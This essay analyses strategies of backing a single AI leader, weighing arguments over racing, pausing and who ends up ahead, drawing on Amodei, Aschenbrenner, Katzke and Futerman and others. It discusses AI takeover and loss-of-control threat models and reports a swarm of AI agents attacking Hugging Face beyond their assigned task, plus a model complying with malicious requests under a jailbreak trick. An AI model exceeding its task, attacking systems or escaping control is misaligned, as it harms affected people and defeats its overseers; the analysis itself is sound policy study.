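# Backing a single AI leader when the wrong actor may end up ahead

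## What it means to back an AI leader, and why it matters who leads

Backing an AI leader means trying to put or keep a particular company or country ahead in AI development, in the belief that very powerful AI will arrive more safely if that actor leads. People do this by founding companies, lobbying for export controls, or writing essays about why their side has to win. They believe both that the world is safer when one actor is clearly ahead and that the actor they back will be the one ahead. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but an argument for the first doesn't support the second.

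"Very powerful AI" here usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than that. Many people in the debate expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successors faster. This kind of rapid progress is usually called an intelligence explosion. If one is coming, a few months' head start could matter far more than it does with ordinary products.

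### The basic terms

The *frontier* is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, even if its developer runs it only in-house and it appears in no ranking. A *lead* is how far the front actor is ahead of the next one, usually measured in months. If a company builds a model in January and its nearest rival matches it in May, the lead was four months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American lead over China has averaged seven months since 2023.

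In a *single-leader* or unipolar world, one actor is so far ahead in AI that no other can check it. An example would be a government whose AI could shut down every rival project and every rival army's communications. In a *many-actor* or multipolar world, several actors stay close enough to counter one another, such as four companies in two countries, each able to match the others' newest systems within half a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the broader term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic would count. A single-leader world might end without becoming a singleton, but it is an obvious way to get one, since an actor with a decisive lead can use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

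A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. An actor with a lead, which is an amount of time, might gain such an advantage from it if AI turns out to be strong enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, illustrates the idea with the Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). A US-led coalition whose military technology was twenty to thirty years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

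But winning a lopsided battle is far from dominating the world. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the much stronger side failed to achieve its political goals. People also dispute whether any single AI project could get far enough ahead. A common objection is that AI progress has no sudden jumps, so competitors stay close. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that gradual progress could still give one project such an advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what happens after the first AGI, says the answer depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it one project can manage without outside suppliers, none of which is known yet.

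### Why one clear leader might be safer

The argument for a clear leader has four steps:

1. With fewer actors at the frontier, fewer can make a fatal mistake.
2. An actor with no close rival feels less pressure to cut corners.
3. A long lead gives its holder time to pause.
4. A dominant actor can enforce rules on everyone else.

The fatal mistake is usually loss of control, in which somebody builds an AI that is far more capable than its makers and has different goals, and they cannot take their power back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies this as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. If *n* actors each run an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 10 percent (a number for illustration only),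 a lone actor runs a 10 percent risk and five actors together run 41 percent. This calculation uses the same *p* no matter who is left, but a lone actor with a 50 percent chance of making the mistake is more dangerous than five careful ones at 10 percent each. So the argument that fewer actors means less risk works with an average leader but fails with a reckless one. It also works only if the others never get far enough to make the mistake themselves, and an actor who is a year behind can still get there a year later.

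The same arithmetic can favour having many AGIs. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether one AGI or many would be safer, assumes that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. With twenty AGIs, the chance that at least one shares them is 88 percent. Which option is safer then depends on whether one bad system is enough to ruin the world or one good system is enough to hold the others back.

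*Situational Awareness* describes the race as advocates of backing a leader see it, with two sides neck and neck and each abandoning caution for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. Without a close rival, any leader, careful or not, has less reason for that fear. But this makes the leader more careful only if competition was what made it careless. If a developer was hurrying for money or glory, or because it never believed in the danger, a comfortable lead changes little.

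Pausing AI development safely takes a careful leader as well as a long lead. Aschenbrenner wants the front actor to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The length of the lead matters because six months is a quarter of a two-year lead but three times a two-month one. Even with enough time, the leader still has to notice the danger, believe it, and prefer waiting to using the advantage at once.

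Backing a leader so that it can enforce safety rules on everyone requires the strongest assumptions. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races among the problems a singleton could prevent. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint, backed by its military power. But an actor that can enforce safety rules on everyone can enforce other rules too. Bostrom notes that when an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run societies can overtake it or serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to provide these remedies.

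### Three ways of backing a leader

A group that expects somebody to build dangerous AI may decide to build frontier AI itself because it believes it would be more careful. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the standard example. Building AI gives the group direct control over a developer's conduct, which lobbying does not, but it also adds a competitor to the field.

In policy, the preferred leader is usually a country, and the tools are subsidies, export controls that keep advanced chips from rivals, and mergers of AI projects. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gentler scheme, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would gradually absorb the private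 developers. The scheme would not ban those developers from training the largest models, but chipmakers would give the partnership preferential, and perhaps one day exclusive, access to buy the most advanced chips, so a company that wanted to work at the frontier would have to join.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the US Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else" moved faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a later OpenAI letter to the US government on the need to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage. Mateusz credits two essays, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with doing most to spread the case for racing in 2024. Writers who argue that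 the careful side must win have little control over who else uses the argument. By 2026 the American president was using a version of it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

Merging AI projects is different from lengthening a lead, though people often propose the first as a way to achieve the second. *Centralisation* means turning several AI projects into one. If three American companies pooled their chips, three American projects would immediately become one. The American lead over China might grow, because the pooled chips could train better models sooner. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that China might speed up in response, so the lead might not grow. Export controls that slow a rival can also lengthen a lead without merging any domestic projects. Somebody who wants fewer actors at the frontier may therefore want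 different policies from somebody who wants a longer lead.

### How the wrong actor ends up ahead

The *preferred leader* is the actor that a strategy tries to put or keep in front. A *wrong leader* is one whose lead the strategy's own advocates would regret. Whether a leader is wrong therefore depends on what those advocates hoped for, not on who deserves to lead. A preferred leader can itself become a wrong leader if it turns into something they would never have backed. A wrong leader can end up ahead in three ways.

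**A rival overtakes the favourite.** At most one party can win a race to AGI, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, takes the risk just as seriously. He recalls that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google in late 2022, but Google was competing seriously a year and a half later. A rival could also overtake the leader without better research. *Situational Awareness* warns that China could steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or copy a finished model, and then go through the intelligence explosion less cautiously than those laboratories would.

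**A government may take over the favoured company.** A government starts with far more hard power than any company in its territory, and it can monitor the company's work. Forethought expects it to intervene, by force or threat, once the company is clearly becoming very powerful. A person who backs a careful company may therefore be backing whichever government is in office at the decisive moment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes the relationship between American AI firms and the state as unsettled, citing the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

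**The backed leader changes from within.** In Forethought's sketch of how this might happen in a company, the chief executive outwits the board and the largest shareholders, colludes with them, or starts to ignore them once AGI is running. A government can also turn authoritarian, which is one reason Forethought would rather see several governments share control of a project. Mateusz raises the possibility that a decisive lead would put effective power in the hands of a small group, corrupt its values, and so erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. These changes are hard to spot from outside because the same company or country stays in the lead throughout.

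### Who is in front in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in AI, and their order depends on the week and the test. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on Artificial Analysis' composite index with 58 points, and Google's best model had 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led both main rankings in the first week of November, according to Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026). By 17 November, Anthropic was back on top with Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design and biology, and Astra came first with 19.3 percent,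 Fable second with 16.4 and Carbon fifth with 10.9. Users who vote blind on the site Arena prefer Carbon and put Fable seventh, according to the late-November table in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The highest Chinese model in that table, Moonshot's Kimi K3, is 22nd overall. China's strength is that dozens of its companies make competitive models, as Gul describes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). All of these rankings cover only released models, so they may miss part of the frontier.

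Someone who backed the leader of the Artificial Analysis index would have chosen Google in the first week of November, but Anthropic two weeks earlier or later. Leads between countries change more slowly, but backers can't make those permanent either. People who build, lobby or argue for a front-runner help create a lead that may pass to somebody else. Are their strategies still wise given that risk, and are some less vulnerable to it than others?

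## The case for putting the best available actor ahead

People who back a leader accept that somebody else may end up in front. They think the attempt is still worth making, because staying out of the race leaves the lead to people who worry less about the dangers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will lead in AI, whatever careful people do.
2. The possible leaders differ greatly in how safely and decently they would use a lead.
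3. Effort can change who leads.
4. A leader can spend its lead on safety.

Because an actor can't do much with a two-week lead, the first premise has to mean more than that somebody will be in front. It has to mean that somebody will build very powerful AI even if the most careful developers refuse to. Anthropic's chief executive believes this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

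The second premise makes the bet both attractive and dangerous. If the candidates were all alike, it wouldn't matter who won. The more they differ, the more good a backer does by helping the right one, but also the more harm the backer does if the lead they helped lengthen then passes to the wrong one.

Advocates of an American lead also rely on claims that they seldom defend. Mateusz separates four: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. People usually debate the fourth and take the other three for granted.

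### The national version

The current form of the argument dates from 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" over China so that it could give up some of that lead when the technology became dangerous. Amodei's "entente strategy" was more about political order. In the passage Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies would get its leverage from "robust military superiority" and from an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. That wording leaves out Aschenbrenner's idea of slowing down near the end. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

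Amodei has kept making the national argument. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in 2025, ChinaTalk quoted him as saying they made export controls "even more existentially important". In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets out the argument in more detail through two scenarios. In the first, Washington tightens its controls on chips and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so that China cannot match a major new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic gives three main reasons for preferring the first:

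- Authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, whose limits have also limited repression. Powerful AI could replace them.
- With a rival close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.
- China is more likely to negotiate seriously about AI safety when the United States has a large advantage.

Anthropic cites safety practices as evidence that the possible leaders differ. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This large difference is in protection against misuse by customers. We can't tell from it which country's developers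 are better at keeping control of a superhuman system, or which would stop if they were ahead.

The evidence that effort can change who leads is mostly about chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad, and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It thinks the United States could lock in a longer lead by closing these routes.

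This plan has the advantage of working mainly by slowing the rival, so a backer can lengthen the lead without bringing dangerous AI any closer. But Anthropic recommends only three kinds of policy in the paper: tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and promotion of American AI exports. None of them would oblige an American company to use any of its lead for safety. The lead would give democracies "breathing room", and Anthropic leaves it to whoever is in charge in 2028 to use it well.

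### Why a careful company would build at the frontier

The company version of the argument starts from the belief that the danger of AI depends on how people build it. In the second pacing essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. If developers' choices change the odds, a developer that chooses well can lower the risk, and can lower it further if others copy its choices.

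Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that competitors can adopt them. It also tries to make good practices useful in hiring. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

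This argument differs from the national one because the company doesn't have to win. Amodei says he doesn't mean a race to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. A developer in second place can also publish research and attract idealistic recruits. He thinks a leading company does more to raise the others' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

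Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and if Anthropic's own practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. The company could also get much of the benefit from second place. So the case for being first depends on how much extra influence first place brings, compared with how much it speeds everyone up. Amodei's hiring story is evidence that a respected company influences its competitors, but not that it has to be ahead of them to do so.

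### What Amodei now asks of the actor in front

In September 2026, with Anthropic in or near the lead, Amodei began calling for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability rises so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform unrelated to their assigned task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

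His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators can check whether the company keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition between companies makes such agreements legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

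Amodei's legislative proposals in the November essay include a waiting period before a much more capable new model may help to improve later frontier models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it.

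Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if the world is six model generations from losing control, six such waits would add up to only 84 days.

Both have a point. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, which is a lot for a company to give up voluntarily. But Amodei says that safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk with "an extra year or two". No American company is that far ahead of the next one, so none could pause for a year and stay in front. So Amodei's plan relies on companies slowing down together, while Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whether or not others slow down too.

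A leader who asks everyone to slow down also invites suspicion. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. If everyone slows down equally, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei presents this as an advantage of coordinated pacing, which he says would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

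### Speeding up now to slow down later

Some people think that a careful company should go faster now so that it can stop for longer at the most dangerous point. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this in 2026 in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that people at frontier companies who think their work might end the world should quit and warn the public. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an opponent and a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Alexander's "Plan C" in four steps:

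1. The companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Plan C is a fallback. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the second might fail.

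Suppose a careful company would reach the dangerous level in month 30 and a careless rival in month 33. The careful company would have three months to make its system safe. If it sped up and arrived in month 24, and the rival's date didn't change, it would have nine months. The rival's arrival sets the deadline, so the world loses nothing if the careful company speeds up, and gains six months of safety work on a system at the dangerous level.

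Those late months may also be worth more than early ones. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, one month of studying a system near the dangerous level is worth several months of waiting for such a system.

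The plan fails if the rival speeds up too. If the careful company's progress helps the rival arrive in month 27, or frightens it into doing so, the lead is still three months and everyone has lost half a year. Even if the rival doesn't speed up, several other things have to go right before anyone gets a useful pause.

The lead has to be long enough. A leader who is *L* months ahead and wants to keep *m* months in reserve can pause for *L* − *m* months if the rival continues at the same pace, but for only (*L* − *m*)/*r* months if the rival works *r* times as fast during the pause. With the seven-month average lead over China that Epoch AI estimates, and two months in reserve, the United States could pause for five months, or two and a half if China doubled its speed. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would come much closer to providing Amodei's extra year or two, but only against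 China, and a single American company would still have to worry about its American competitors.

To know when to stop, the leader also needs tests that detect a dangerous model before it does any damage, and a fair idea of how far behind its rivals are, counting their unreleased models. It has to keep anyone from stealing the paused model. Rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the company can use, but a thief who copied the weights would end the lead in a day.

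If several careful companies are nearly level, they all have to stop at the same time. akash quotes a developer that expects to slow down or pause only if others at or near the frontier do the same and outsiders can verify it. The same post includes a warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

Finally, the leader has to want to stop when the time comes. By then it will have spent years hiring people, raising money and making promises in order to go faster, and it will own the most valuable technology in the world. Vitalik complains that Plan C and the openly domineering version of the race are nearly the same in practice. Until the pause begins, a company that intends to stop and a company that only says so will both be building as fast as they can, so backers have to choose between them years before seeing whether either will stop. Anthropic's six-week delay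 is some evidence that it will give up time voluntarily, but giving up most of a decisive lead would be much harder.

### Answers to the worry about the wrong leader

Backers have three replies to people who fear that the wrong actor will end up ahead.

**Abstaining also affects who leads.** If a careful company leaves the frontier, its competitors move up. Amodei says not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This argument is right that staying out of the race still influences it, but it assumes that abstaining means stopping for good and getting nothing in return.

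*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes another option, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its capability research, on terms it defines itself, and moves those staff to alignment and product work. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again. The company would lose some of its lead, but it wouldn't permanently give up its place at the frontier, and it would find out whether its competitors were willing to stop. The answer might be unclear, though, since a rival could spend months claiming to be considering a pause.

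People also disagree about who has to prove their case. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. Mowshowitz doesn't think the fact that others would carry on makes continuing as respectable a default as stopping.

The argument that the other leader would be worse is stronger for some dangers than for others. If the fear is that a government will use AI to watch and repress its citizens, it plausibly matters a great deal whether that government answers to voters. But an American superintelligence that nobody controls is no safer than a Chinese one, so the leader's political system affects the risk of losing control only to the extent that it makes developers more careful.

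In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

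Between American companies, the claimed difference is smaller. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The difference in severity could mean that some companies are better than others, but it doesn't support the idea that one is safe and the rest are reckless. To justify backing one company, the difference must be large enough to outweigh how much that company speeds up the race.

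**Rivals would race anyway.** Among American companies, this was easier to believe before September 2026. The research group AI Impacts had once asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all said that AI was a grave danger, couldn't agree to pause. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported slowing down on the day Amodei published his first pacing essay. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Agreeing in public is easy, and none of them promised to stop. But it is hard to argue that they will race whatever happens when they have said they would rather slow down.

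Governments were less willing, and Parekh describes both Washington and Beijing as turning the idea down. Some advocates of an American lead don't want to use it to pause. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applauds President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Somebody who helps build a national lead so that the country can later pause is therefore working alongside people who will oppose the pause.

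The possibility that China would continue if the United States slowed down doesn't by itself mean the United States has to hurry. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers, so the country with more of it could slow down for a while and still be faster overall. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might misjudge its position and fall behind.

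Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now takes a similar view, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This makes the threat of a Chinese victory a weaker reason to hurry. If America's advantage in computing power is large and lasting, American companies can spend more time on safety now, without first racing to extend their lead. A fragile advantage gives them more reason to hurry, but also less reason to expect that they will still be ahead when they want to pause.

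## The case that racing for a lead defeats its own purpose

Most people who want their side to lead in AI admit that a race is dangerous, but they think losing it would be worse. Their critics reply that racing makes the outcomes these people fear more likely, so a country could regret the race even if it came first.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case using only premises that advocates of racing already hold. An American who wants to race to superintelligence has to believe two things:

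1. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Other states know this and will act rationally to protect their own survival.

Nobody would need a crash programme without the first belief, or have much reason to expect one from a rival without the second. Katzke and Futerman work out what would follow if both beliefs were true, without claiming that either is.

To be decisive, a military advantage has to come suddenly, because other countries would keep up with gradual gains, and it has to be large enough to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman think a country seeking such an advantage would face three dangers in turn: a war before the AI system is finished, loss of control once it is, and then a seizure of power at home. If, for illustration, a country had an 80 percent chance of surviving each, it would have a 51 percent chance of surviving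 all three, and it would still have to beat its rival.

### War before the finish line

Suppose China's leaders believe that an American project will soon be able to disarm them. If they care most about survival, they can't wait. They could attack the data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons or missiles, betting that the United States wouldn't answer a limited strike with nuclear war. They would have to attack before the system was finished, because by assumption it would then be unbeatable. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

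China could also steal the system instead of attacking it. If its spies can copy the model's weights, the American lead disappears. If American security is good enough to stop them, an attack becomes more tempting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and none of them helps an advocate of racing much:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States doesn't need to either.
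- The United States might keep its progress secret. But even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers.
- China might think it could win the race itself. But then the race would have to be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

The last of these is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead in order to pause, because if these premises hold, a lead long enough for a comfortable pause is also long enough to provoke an attack.

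Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would start such a war. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a rival might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

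Katzke and Futerman also describe ways a war could start without a deliberate plan to prevent superintelligence. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might believe they would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. And a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway. These dangers exist even if governments are sometimes irrational or poorly informed. But when Katzke and Futerman argue that a government would start a war deliberately, they assume perfectly rational and well-informed governments, as the advocates of racing do. They therefore show that someone who accepts both of the advocates' premises can't expect a peaceful race, but not how likely a war is when governments are often confused.

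Sarah Kreps draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, she suggests that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when states don't know what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires both speed and openness, but a faster race would probably be more secretive, because racers have a reason to hide research that competitors might copy.

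### Less chance to make the system safe

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue that whatever your estimate of that risk, it should be higher if you also think the system would be militarily decisive, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its maker's army. And if the advantage has to come as a sudden leap, researchers will have tested their control methods only on much weaker systems and will have very little time to invent new ones.

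Gradual AI progress would be easier to control than a sudden leap, but it would give rivals time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. This makes it hard to find a safe speed for a race. It also means that the danger of losing control and the danger from rivals probably wouldn't both be at their worst in the same scenario, since a sudden leap gives rivals less warning. Adding together the worst case of each would overstate the total risk.

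Advocates of building at the frontier say that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give two answers in *Against racing to AGI*, both of which hold even if powerful models are useful. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. A developer that is racing also has less use for what they learn. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and finding out that it is does little good if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

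Somebody who wants to hurry now and pause later can rebut the first answer, because they plan to make up the lost time when the models are most worth studying. The second is harder to rebut, since the plan depends on being able to stop and competition makes stopping difficult.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that advocates of racing pay too much attention to a single danger. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

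- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- One country starts a war to stop another from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand over more and more power to AI because their competitors are doing so, until they can't get it back.

If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, they would prevent only the first of these catastrophes. Preventing the others would also require laws, treaties and institutions, and a better model does little to speed up a treaty negotiation. Several of these catastrophes could also happen years after the first AGI, so the country that won the race would still face most of its problems.

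### Who wins, and what becomes of the winner

The simplest danger that Rendall and colleagues raise is that the United States might lose the race. The choice is between racing, which either country might win, and not racing. Americans who want to race usually compare an American victory with a Chinese one, as if racing guaranteed that America would win. If the United States hurries and still comes second, it gets the outcome it feared, and both sides have had less time for safety work.

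Coming first wouldn't be enough either. Rendall and colleagues find several unstated assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan to use up part of an American lead and then set up an international safety regime. The plan assumes that China won't attack while America finishes, and that Washington can then intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It also assumes that the American government will want a safety regime, which it may not. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues say it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

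Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that winning would concentrate power within the winning country. A company, the head of a government project or part of the security services might control a system that can defeat foreign armies, and would then have the same advantage over everyone else at home. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would survive only if those few people were both competent and well-meaning. They agree that a democratic United States would be a better dominant power than China or Russia, but doubt that it would still be democratic after building such a system quickly and in secret.

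This is a strong objection to wanting America to win because of its checks and balances, though not a conclusive one. A country might find a way to divide control of the system between institutions, or build an AI that refuses illegal orders. But somebody would have to design these safeguards before the system was finished, and racing leaves less time to do it.

### A lead that decides nothing

So far the critics have granted that superintelligence would be decisive. Mateusz considers what happens if it isn't.

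Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims. Three are about the prize and America's ability to win it, and if they were true and no other country reacted, it would be natural to conclude that America should try. The fourth is that racing is still America's best option, and this claim fails if other countries react strongly enough. Countries do react, as the Soviet Union did when it built its own bomb after the American one. To defend the fourth claim, an advocate has to compare America after a race with America without one. Showing that America would finish ahead of China isn't enough, because a country can extend its lead over a rival and still be worse off than before.

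Mateusz also doubts that America could achieve dominance soon. If it couldn't, a race might leave the two sides roughly level, as in the Cold War, but with AI weapons and possibly AI in charge of some nuclear weapons. Or America might gain enough of an advantage to win a war at great cost, or to bargain harder, but not to dictate terms.

Advocates seldom explain what America should do with an advantage like that. It could attack China before China caught up, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when it had similar reasons to. It could try to cripple Chinese AI by hacking. But Stuxnet, the cyberattack usually cited as a model for this, took years to prepare and targeted Iran, which has far fewer technical experts than China. Mateusz concludes that if America wouldn't use the advantage, there was no point in racing for it.

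That goes too far, because an indecisive lead can still bring money, better weapons and influence over technical standards. An article in Lawfare rightly argues that American superiority in AI can be useful at the margin, but that race talk makes those marginal benefits sound like absolute necessities. A marginal benefit can justify subsidies or export controls, but not a substantial risk of human extinction.

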